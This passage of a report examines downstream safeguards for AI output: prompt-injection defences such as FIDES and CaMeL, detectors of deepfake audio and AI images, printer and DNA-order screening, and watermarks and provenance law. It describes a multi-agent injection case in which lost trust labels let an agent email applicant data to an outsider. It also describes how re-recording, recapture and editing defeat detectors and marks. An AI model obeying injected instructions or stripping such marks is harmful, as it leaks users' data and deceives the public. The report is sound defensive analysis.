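Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. When the same rules were added to the ordinary agent, it completed 42%. Some of FIDES's failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the placeholders. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

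The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This is a fair way to test whether the rules work, but a company can't know in advance which types of data attackers will use. Microsoft announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), where it acknowledges that the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets one label may therefore leave a security gap without noticing it.

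FIDES as first described also checked an agent's use of tools but treated its replies to the user as harmless. EchoLeak is a counterexample because the reply itself caused a request to an outside server. Costa and colleagues mention that developers can check replies too, and Microsoft now suggests treating a displayed link to an unapproved site as a public channel. Under that rule, the software would block a reply that put confidential data in such a link.

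*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent gives work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have worked.

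The remaining attacks succeeded because labels were lost between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The first agent read the applicant database, which contained a malicious instruction, and correctly labelled the contents as untrusted. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the label wasn't passed on with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data, much as a parameterised query does. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded.

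On a second benchmark, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a typical task needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL, which makes CaMeL slower and more expensive to run.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and other defences on newly written attacks. An undefended agent let through 17.5% of the attacks. CaMeL let through 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of its tasks, while PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be only two attacks. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be chance. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for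 an agent that answers routine questions. For an agent that can move large sums of money, a company might accept CaMeL's many refused tasks in return for a fixed rule about what an email can make the agent do.

### One command in two tutorials

Suppose a programming tutorial tells readers to open a temporary folder and run a command that permanently deletes everything in the current folder. The advice is correct, because the program will recreate those files when it needs them. A second tutorial, about freeing disk space, gives the same command but doesn't tell readers to open the temporary folder first, so a reader who runs it in their photo folder loses their photos.

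A monitor that reads the whole second tutorial might detect the missing step. It couldn't if someone asked an AI system only for the command and later pasted the correct answer into their own tutorial. Apple's alert doesn't distinguish between the two tutorials, because it depends on the reader's habits and where the text came from. Information-flow labels don't either, since both tutorials are public text from a website.

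Blocking the command would make the first tutorial useless. The AI system could instead write a command that names the temporary folder, so that what it deletes doesn't depend on which folder is open. If the reader has no folder of that name, the command deletes nothing. This small change keeps part of the tutorial's context with the command when someone copies it.

The terminal can check what the folder contains, which the tutorial's author can't do. It could warn the reader that the command will delete 4,000 photos, or it could move the files to the bin so the reader can recover them. The bin is safer because it also helps people who ignore warnings, but it wouldn't help if a command sent the photos to a stranger.

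## Printed, re-recorded and manufactured outputs

An AI system's output becomes physical when someone prints a picture, plays speech through a loudspeaker or makes an object from a design. If someone later scans the page or records the sound, the output becomes digital again, but the new file comes from a scanner, camera or microphone instead of the AI system. This conversion defeats some checks but hardly affects others.

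### What a physical copy loses and keeps

Suppose a man asks an image generator for a realistic photograph of his town's high street under two metres of water, and prints it in a neighbourhood newsletter. A worried reader photographs the page and posts the photograph online. The social media platform receives a new file with metadata that describes the reader's phone. Much of the fine detail in the original pixels is lost under patterns from the ink, the paper and the phone's camera. The platform also has no access to the man's account or the conversation in which he asked for a fake.

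A photograph of a printed image of a flooded street still shows the street, and people can read the shop signs in it. Speech keeps its words when someone plays it aloud and records it again. A manufactured object keeps its function, so a 3D-printed bracket holds up a shelf even if nobody kept the design file.

A check on meaning can therefore start again once the content is digital. OCR can read a scanned page and a transcription program can process a recording, though both usually make more errors than on a clean original. A check on origin, meaning whether an AI system made the content, is harder because much of the evidence was in the fine detail. The original file's metadata is also lost, although developers design some watermarks to survive.

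The meaning of a physical text can also depend on what reads it. For example, people may ignore a printed sign, but a robot with a vision model may read the words and follow them as instructions.

### Deepfake detectors and re-recorded speech

A speech deepfake detector looks for traces that voice generators leave in the sound, many of which people can't hear. It gives each clip a score, and the operator chooses the threshold that separates "real" from "fake". A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more real speech. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) defines the equal error rate (EER) as the error rate at the threshold where the detector mislabels the same share of real and fake clips. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

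*Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well audio deepfake detectors work on clips that have been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Its dataset, ReplayDF, covers 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, six languages and four voice generators. Each combination has 480 re-recorded clips, half real and half synthetic, for a total of 52,320.

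All six publicly available detectors did worse on the re-recorded clips. The researchers then trained the best design, W2V2-AASIST, on five other datasets in turn. The best version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original clips and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones.

Where fakes are rare, the higher error rate mostly adds false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 calls to a bank use a synthetic voice. A detector that misses 4.7% of fakes and wrongly flags 4.7% of genuine calls will flag about 95 fakes and 465 genuine calls. If both error rates rise to 18.2%, it will flag about 82 fakes and 1,800 genuine calls, so fewer than one flag in 20 will be correct.

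A detector in daily use normally keeps the same threshold, which changes how its mistakes are distributed. The table shows the percentage of clips that the best version classified correctly at a fixed threshold.

| Source of the clips | Original | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark (synthetic) | 82.6 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS (synthetic) | 82.2 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
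| XTTS v1.1 (synthetic) | 100.0 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 (synthetic) | 100.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| Real speech | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |

Average recall across the four generators fell from 91% to 55%, while the detector's results on real speech barely changed. A bank using this detector might not notice the problem for some time, because genuine customers would have no more trouble than before.

Müller and colleagues think that re-recording removes or hides the traces the detector relies on. Background noise doesn't explain the result, because when they added noise to the original clips, the detector's accuracy changed by about three percentage points at most. The detector was also less accurate on recordings that listeners rated lower for quality (a correlation of 0.42).

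The extra training in the last column used clips altered with room impulse responses, which are measurements of how a room and its equipment change a sound. This lowered the EER on re-recorded speech from 18.2% to about 11%, still more than twice the original 4.7%. The test was also easier than real use, because the measurements came from the same 109 set-ups that produced the test recordings, and a bank wouldn't have measurements of a fraudster's room and equipment.

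### Training on real re-recordings

Detectors can also learn from speech re-recorded from a loudspeaker. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) found that detectors trained on existing datasets averaged 59.6% accuracy on replayed audio. Its own dataset has more than 80,000 clips, about half of them re-recorded, and the training set leaves out some voice generators, rooms and devices. On these unfamiliar conditions, the best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 42.9% after training on an older standard dataset and 11.9% after training on EchoFake. Its EER on familiar conditions was 0.27%, so it had learned a good deal about particular equipment and generators.

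In *ReplayFactor* (November 2026), He, Zhou and colleagues reduced the 11.9% EER to 3.05%. They trained a detector to judge separately whether a voice is human and whether the sound has come through a loudspeaker. They also gave it measurements sensitive to small changes at high frequencies. Without those measurements, the EER was 8.11%.

The 3.05% isn't comparable with the ReplayDF figures, because it comes from a test in which a replayed recording of a real person counts as an attack. This makes sense for a bank that identifies customers by voice, since a thief could play a recording of a customer. But a detector can do well on this test by recognising loudspeaker playback, even if it can't tell a real voice from a synthetic one once both have been replayed. A journalist checking whether a recording of a politician's speech is genuine needs a detector that can make that distinction.

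He and colleagues ran their detector on ReplayDF without further training. Its F1 score was 40.3 out of 100 for re-recorded synthetic speech and 38.3 for re-recorded real speech. These scores are poor, though much higher than the 25.9 and 7.7 of the best earlier detectors in the comparison.

Unfamiliar equipment seems to hinder the detection of synthetic speech more than unfamiliar voice generators do. He et al. made about 185,000 re-recordings of synthetic Chinese speech with 90 pairs of devices, including smart glasses. Their detector correctly classified 97.0% of clips from generators it hadn't trained on, 83.0% of clips from new devices and 73.8% when both were new. All these clips were synthetic, so the test doesn't measure false positives. Loudspeakers differ in how much they weaken high frequencies, which may be why training on one doesn't transfer well to another.

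A company that controls the microphone can partly solve this. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, studied detectors built only to recognise replayed speech. A detector trained on one device's microphone often did no better than chance on another's, but with ten minutes of recordings from the new device, it matched a detector trained only for that device. A smart speaker maker could easily collect those recordings, but this would be much harder for a phone company whose customers use thousands of different handsets.

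The microphone's maker could also add another sensor. *VoxAnchor* (2026) uses radar to check that a live throat is vibrating while someone speaks. It accepted over 97% of genuine speakers, under 5% of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech. This avoids searching for faint traces in the sound, but it only works while the person is speaking to the device, so it can't check a clip recorded earlier on an ordinary phone.

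### Photographs of printed pictures

AI-image detectors have a similar problem. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images. They divided the images equally among four treatments: scanning a colour printout, photographing a printout, photographing a screen and photographing a projected image. For comparison, they sent the original files through social media and messaging apps two to six times.

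After the physical treatments, 16 of the 17 detectors caught fewer AI images. The table shows four of these detectors, along with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of AI images that each system caught, and the last gives the percentage of real images that it passed as real.

| System | AI images: original | AI images: shared online | AI images: recaptured | Real images: recaptured |
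|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 96.2 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 98.9 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 98.8 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 76.9 |

DIRE's results show why a developer can't rely on a test of online sharing alone. Repeated compression by social media apps didn't affect its results, but it missed nearly every AI image that had been recaptured from paper or a screen. It scored 98.9% on real images at that point because it was labelling almost everything real.

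AIDE held up best among these four. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it uses information about the scene's content, most of which survives printing. But its performance was lower to begin with, and it wrongly flagged about 17% of the recaptured real images. A platform where most pictures are real might get more false alarms from AIDE than it could review.

Li and colleagues report the four physical treatments together, so their results don't show whether detectors have more trouble with printouts than with screens. The general-purpose models they tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Explaining the effects of recapture to GPT-4o and telling it to concentrate on the main content raised its overall accuracy on these images from 73.1% to 78.6%, and newer models may do better still.

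People also found recaptured AI images harder to identify than the originals. Among 192 participants, those who judged everyday scenes caught 64.9% of the original AI images and 42.0% of the recaptured ones. After seeing a few examples, they caught 63.2% of the recaptured ones. Those who judged news scenes, such as wars and disasters, did worse. They caught 46.2% of the originals and 29.2% of the recaptured images, and the figure for recaptured images rose to 38.4% after they saw examples.

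The picture of the flooded high street belongs to this harder group. The platform might do better to check whether the street flooded, for example by looking at weather reports or other photographs of the street that day. That check works just as well on a photograph of a newsletter as on the original file.

### Checks at the machine

A machine that turns designs into physical objects can refuse a job wherever the design came from. Its check therefore covers designs from people and from open AI models, which an AI company's output monitor never inspects. How well the check works depends heavily on who controls the machine and what the check has to recognise, as the examples of banknotes, gun parts and DNA show.

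| | Banknotes | 3D-printed gun parts | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the check | Makers of copiers and image software | Printer makers, under new state laws | Companies that make DNA |
| Who has the machine | The user | The user | The company |
| What it recognises | Features of the printed note | Shapes like those of known gun parts | Sequences like those of known dangers |
| Main weaknesses | Equipment without the check | Altered designs, harmless parts with similar shapes, older printers | Different sequences with a similar function, suppliers that don't screen |

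Banknote recognition is the oldest of the three. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, and some check for a pattern of small rings that many countries print on their money. A group of central banks also developed a detection system for computers, which some hardware and software makers have adopted voluntarily. Adobe Photoshop, for example, can recognise a protected note, block the image and direct the user to the rules on reproducing money.

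Banknotes are a favourable case for a defender because the central bank designs the note and can add features for machines to find. A forgery must also look like the real thing, so a forger who removes those features risks making the copy less convincing. If an image generator drew a banknote accurately enough to fool a careful cashier, the picture might well contain the features that a copier is built to detect. A rough imitation would be more likely to get past the copier but easier for a person to spot.

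The check can hinder a museum that wants to print a picture of a banknote in a catalogue. Central banks keep many of the technical details secret, which makes the system harder to defeat but also makes it harder for outsiders to measure its recall or false positives.

### 3D printers and gun parts

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic or another material. Most of the gun designs that worry lawmakers are files people share online, but a check in the printer would treat an AI-generated design the same way.

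US police recovered and reported nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press report. The figures don't show how many were made with 3D printers. Several states have considered requiring printers to block the printing of gun parts, and New York and California passed laws in 2026.

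New York's governor signed its law on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). A working group will first advise on whether blocking is technologically feasible. Unless the group reports that it isn't, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the state to publish performance standards within nine months of receiving that advice. The state may also keep a library of gun files for comparison.

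California's bill became law on 26 September, but its main requirement depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) sets out the timetable. By July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

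The final law is much weaker than earlier drafts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version would have allowed sales only of printers that had blocking technology and appeared on a state list. That ban was due to begin in December 2029 and didn't depend on ASTM. Under the final law, if ASTM publishes a standard in June 2029, state guidance could come as late as 2031. If ASTM never publishes one, the sales ban may never have any effect. Neither state yet requires shops to sell printers with blocking technology.

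Both laws also concern sales. The campaign group Everytown, which supports California's law, describes it as focused on future sales of consumer printers. The Associated Press reports that there are already over 3 million 3D printers in the world, and those in the two states will keep working as before.

### Whether a printer can recognise a gun part

The basic method is to compare each new design with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. An employee of Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes, told the Associated Press that this kind of search is mature and ready for the job. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as other parts. His example is a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun.

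These views conflict less than they seem to. Finding a close copy of a known file is fairly easy, and software could probably do it well. But comparing shapes cannot show whether an ordinary tube or spring is meant for a gun. A printer check might therefore stop a beginner who downloads a well-known design and prints it unchanged, but do little against someone who can alter designs. Physna has a commercial interest in the first claim, and neither side offers a measured recall or false-positive rate.

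Gun parts are harder to recognise than banknotes because no central authority adds marks to them. A part only has to work, so a designer can change many features that don't affect its function. A check broad enough to catch all these variations will also block more toys, tools and replacement parts. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, makes both points. His association supports the laws, but he told the Associated Press that they won't work and are "more of a political statement than anything else."

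Where the check runs also matters, because a design changes form on its way to the printer. Software on a computer cuts the three-dimensional shape into layers and turns each layer into a list of movements. A check in that software can examine the whole shape, but it gives no protection if the printer accepts jobs from other software. A check inside the printer covers every job, but it has to work out the shape from the list of movements.

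Under an earlier California draft, a manufacturer could put the check in the printer's built-in software or in the program that prepares the print, according to the trade publication 3D Printing Industry. The draft also listed "handshake authentication", which could let a printer reject jobs from programs it doesn't recognise. This would close the gap between the software and the printer, but it could also block the free, open-source programs that many hobbyists use.

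Privacy is another concern. If the printer sends every design to a company's server for comparison, an inventor has to trust that company with unfinished work. If the library is kept on the printer, the designs stay private, but the library goes out of date unless the owner installs updates.

### DNA orders

Researchers who need a piece of DNA often order it from a company, sending the sequence as text. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins before making the DNA. Unlike a copier or a 3D printer, the machine that makes the DNA belongs to the company that runs the check, and the customer receives only the product.

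Proteins with rather different sequences can do the same job, so similarity is again an imperfect guide to function. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues reported that the screening software then in use couldn't reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. After developers updated the software, it detected on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their original function. The researchers made none of the proteins, so the 97% depends on predictions about which versions would work.

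The update shows an advantage of screening orders at the supplier. Once a supplier installs better software, every later order goes through it, whereas a new printer standard doesn't change the printers people already own. The update still only helps at suppliers that screen their orders and keep their software up to date.

About 3% of the most worrying versions still passed the updated software. Before it ships anything, a DNA company can also ask who the customer is, where they work and why they need the sequence. That gives it another chance to stop a dangerous order whose sequence looks harmless.

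## Metadata, watermarks and labels that travel with content

The social media platform that received the photograph of the flooded street had no record that AI had made the picture. AI companies try to prevent this with provenance marks, mainly signed metadata attached to a file, invisible watermarks in the content, fingerprints stored in a database, and labels people can see or hear.

A provenance mark shows where content came from but not whether it is harmful, so a later check that finds a mark still has to assess the harm separately. An AI-generated image of a flooded street would carry the same mark in a novel as in a hoax, and a genuine photograph of a flood can do just as much damage as the hoax if it is given a false date.

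### Signed metadata

Most picture files contain metadata, such as the date and the camera model, and anyone can change it with free software. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a digital signature that reveals such changes. Companies often call this signed metadata Content Credentials.

After an AI system makes a picture, software from the company that runs the system calculates a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if any part of the picture does. The software puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements about the tool, the date and any edits. It then signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the company.

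Anyone with a compatible program can read the manifest. The program verifies the signature, checks that the signer is on a trusted list and recalculates the hash. If all three checks pass, neither the picture nor the manifest has changed since the company signed it. This doesn't prove the content is true, as *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out, because a signer can still lie or make a mistake.

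The manifest's main weakness is that software can copy a picture or video without it. A journalist at The Decoder, a technology news site, tried two ordinary ways of downloading a video from OpenAI's Sora app, and only one preserved the video's credentials.

### Invisible watermarks in pictures and sound

An invisible watermark is part of the content. An encoder makes changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern those changes form. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a family of such watermarks for images, audio, video and text.

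A watermark can hold much less information than a manifest. It often holds only an ID number, which can point to a fuller record in a database. Detection is also probabilistic, so a detector will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there.

The watermark's owner decides who can read it. Some companies keep the detector for their own staff, some share it with groups such as journalists and platforms, and some let anyone use it. A public detector would help worried readers most, but Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use its results to learn how the watermark works. They recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone.

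NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether Google's Gemini chatbot could recognise pictures from Google's image generator with their watermarks, presumably the visible ones, removed. Gemini was right in all five tests. This is encouraging, but a detector that missed 30% of pictures would still recognise all five about 17% of the time.

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, several words may be suitable, and the model uses a random number to pick one. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark, a version of SynthID's method for text, replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with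 the key can check how often the words agree with it.

Suppose, to simplify, that every choice is between two equally good words and the key always determines which one Claude uses. A human writer's choices would match the key about half the time by luck. If someone edits Claude's text and leaves half of its choices intact, about 75% will still match, because half of the rest will match by luck. In a passage with 20 choices, that is 15 matches, and about 2% of human passages would have at least that many. With 200 choices, it is 150 matches, which would happen by luck less than once in a billion passages. The real method is more complicated, but it also works better on longer text.

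The watermark can only use words that the model is free to choose. Facts, sums and code leave the model few choices, so they carry less of the watermark. A complete rewrite by a person removes it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation may also leave too little to detect. Six older Claude models may not apply the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

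Claude's text watermark can also appear on a person's own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format a press release could add an AI signature to a human draft. This is most likely with a translation, because Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected. But if Claude also produces the finished file in a supported format, the file's signed metadata will show that Claude processed it, even if little of the text changed.

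Only selected organisations can use the text detector so far, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers, so an ordinary email filter can't check the payroll notice for the watermark. A notice that short might not contain a detectable one anyway. Watermarks also work poorly for several other outputs that cause trouble after leaving a chat window. A terminal command has to be exact, which leaves little room for a watermark, and Young and colleagues say there is no robust way yet to watermark pure black-and-white images, which include most QR codes.

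### Stored fingerprints and visible labels

Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The company calculates a "soft" hash of a picture, which is designed to stay the same when the picture changes slightly, and stores it in a database. Someone with access to the database can later hash another picture and look for a match. Two different pictures can occasionally have the same soft hash, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. The database also becomes expensive for video, which may need a hash for every frame.

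Fingerprints can help identify harmful content if people have already reviewed the content in the database. PhotoDNA, for example, compares pictures with known images of child sexual abuse. A match shows that a picture closely resembles a known image, whether the picture came from a camera or an AI system. The method doesn't work for a new picture that nobody has reviewed.

Visible labels include a logo in the corner of a video, a spoken notice in a recording and the words "AI-generated" beside a post. People need no special software to read them, but they are the easiest marks to remove or forge. A label beside a post is also lost when someone downloads the picture, because the label is part of the platform's page.

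### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its notice, which viewers had to open the description to see, read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

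One video is a small sample, but it is still informative because a platform's software probably treats most files of the same type alike. The test doesn't show what the platforms did with still pictures or with videos from other AI systems. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit at about the same time. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

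In a later audit using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether content was labelled depended on how it was made, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. Some failures began when the content was generated, since Meta's own generator didn't seem to add Content Credentials.

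The Post and Indicator measured different things, so a platform could score well in Indicator's audit and still fail the Post's. A platform can read the credentials in an uploaded video, put a label beside the post and then discard the credentials. Viewers on that platform see the label, but if one of them downloads the video and sends it to a friend, the friend gets neither the label nor the credentials.

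All of this content came from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and nobody tried to disguise it. The platforms would presumably label a smaller share of deliberately deceptive content.

### Other hops

The table shows what is likely to happen to each mark at six common hops. Only the first row includes measured results, which come from the Post and Indicator. The other entries are expectations based on how the marks work. Researchers may have tested some of them, and results will vary by product.

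| Hop | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Stored fingerprint | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-upload to a platform | Measured: lost on 8 of 8 platforms (one video) | Should survive ordinary processing | Should still match | Logo stays. Measured: platforms labelled 14% to 67% of AI content |
| Screenshot | Lost | May survive | May match if the picture fills the screenshot | Logo stays unless someone crops it |
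| Compression | Lost, or no longer matches the file | Should survive if mild | Should match if mild | Stays |
| Printing and re-photographing | Lost | Uncertain | Uncertain, because angle and lighting change | Logo stays unless someone crops it |
| Playing aloud and re-recording | Lost | Uncertain | Uncertain | Spoken notice stays unless someone cuts it |
| Retyping or translating text | Lost | Exact retyping keeps it; translation may remove it | Exact text may match; a translation probably won't | Easy to leave out |

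Signed metadata is the most informative mark and the easiest to lose. Losing it matters a great deal for pictures that people share as screenshots, but less for a signed photograph on a newspaper's own website, where readers can check the original file.

Photographing a printed page can also produce a new mark that is accurate but misleading. Some recent phones and cameras sign the photographs they take. If the worried reader had photographed the newsletter with one of these phones, the new file would have carried a valid credential showing that a camera took the picture. The credential would have been correct, because the phone did photograph a page, but a viewer who saw only the words "captured with a camera" could easily have concluded that the street had flooded.

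### Combining marks

Different steps damage different marks, so a company can combine several. In April, OpenAI described C2PA metadata and an unnamed invisible watermark for Images 2.0, along with internal tools to help identify its own pictures. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses C2PA metadata and SynthID, and it applies the SynthID watermark in ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its API for developers.

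Including outside developers closes the kind of gap the Post found in 2025, when the developer version of Sora added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. The two marks also complement each other, since the metadata can hold a detailed history that anyone can read and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's system cards don't report how often either mark survives, so the benefit of using both is plausible but hard to quantify.

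Young and colleagues examined what a checker can conclude from C2PA, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed that a company makes and signs the content on secure servers and that the watermark and fingerprint both lead to a stored copy of the manifest. Each check can succeed, fail or give a confusing answer. The researchers identified 60 combinations of results, of which 20 give high confidence about the file's origin. All 20 fit one of two descriptions:

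- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
- The manifest is missing from the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

The other 40 combinations give lower confidence or none. The combinations aren't equally common, so the share of online pictures that would pass isn't necessarily a third. Most pictures still have no marks.

Under the second description, the watermark can help verify a file that has lost its manifest only if the picture itself is an exact copy. A screenshot or a photograph of a printed page has different pixels, so the hash won't match even if the watermark survives and leads to the right record. The checker can't tell from the watermark alone whether someone compressed the picture or changed its meaning. For most of the hops in the table, even a successful combination therefore gives a clue rather than proof.

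Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to trained investigators. This would prevent some false accusations, but it would also withhold clues that might help a worried reader. A tool could show weaker results with a clear explanation, but the researchers worry that people would trust these results too much.

### What the law requires

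The European Union and California both require marks on AI-generated content. The California dates below come from Young and colleagues' January 2026 account, when lawmakers were still working on amendments.

| Date | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New AI systems must mark their output; organisations that publish deepfakes must label them |
| August 2026 | California | AI providers must add hidden marks, offer visible ones and provide a public detection tool |
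| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to systems that were on the market before August |
| January 2027 | California | Large platforms must look for provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Companies that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |
| January 2028 | California | New cameras, phones and recorders must offer to add provenance data |

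Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. The EU gave older systems four extra months to comply, and that period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Large companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty doesn't apply where a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied.

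A voluntary code gives companies a practical way to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, and Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, the code generally requires two kinds of mark because no single kind is good enough. In practice, these are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark.

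According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, argues that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. Exempting texts shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, therefore makes sense for writers, and a detector would struggle with such short passages anyway. But many fraudulent messages are that short, so they are exempt too.

The February 2027 deadline may matter most for downstream checks. At present, someone with a picture that has no visible mark may have to try each AI company's detector in turn. Under the code, companies can instead support a common system that sends a query to the right detector, add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, or run a shared detector. A platform that handles millions of pictures a day could hardly use the watermarks without an arrangement like these.

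IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that under the code, signatories should also keep existing metadata, where feasible, when someone gives their AI system a marked file to transform. This protects the mark when a picture goes from one AI tool to another. This provision doesn't apply to social media platforms that remove metadata on upload, but California's law does. If the law's platform duties take effect as planned, most of what the Post found in 2025 would be hard to defend in California in 2027.

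California also plans to stop websites from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't add durable marks. Where feasible, the marks must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues think current technology can't produce such marks. They say beginners can remove visible marks and experts can remove even the best invisible ones.

They also worry that the platform rule could backfire. The rule refers to provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, some of which have no signature. A platform might then display a date or camera model that someone has edited, and users might trust it because the platform showed it.

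### Whether a mark could carry the source's judgement

An AI company's monitor can read the conversation that produced a picture, but later checks normally can't. Marks might fill this gap, since the company could in principle add a signed statement of how it judged the content. For the painkiller chart, the statement might be "dosing advice for adults only", which a phone could show as a warning when it displays the chart.

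Current marks record that AI was involved, but not whether a safety monitor flagged the content, so a good chart and a dangerous one can carry the same mark. A company normally blocks output that its monitor flags as harmful, so the marked content people receive has usually passed the monitor already. If the monitor failed to flag a chart that shows a toddler beside an adult dose, attaching a signed copy of the monitor's result would only spread the mistake.

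Content from models that don't add marks is a larger problem. People can run open models on their own computers without marking the output, and criminals have good reason to do so. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 AI-generated pictures, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are deceptive. If 600 of the harmless pictures and 10 of the deceptive ones are marked, only 1.6% of the marked pictures are deceptive, compared with 23% of the unmarked ones. A filter that was stricter with marked pictures would mostly inconvenience honest people. The platform can't just be stricter with unmarked pictures, because they also include nearly all ordinary photographs. Detectors that look for other traces of AI generation can help, but they become less reliable after content is printed or re-recorded.

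Both forged and accurate marks can mislead viewers. A fraudster might sign a synthetic picture with a stolen certificate so that it appears to come from a camera. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph might make a trivial edit with an AI tool, which adds an accurate mark. If a website shows only "AI-modified", the whole photograph would look fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part changed, with a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

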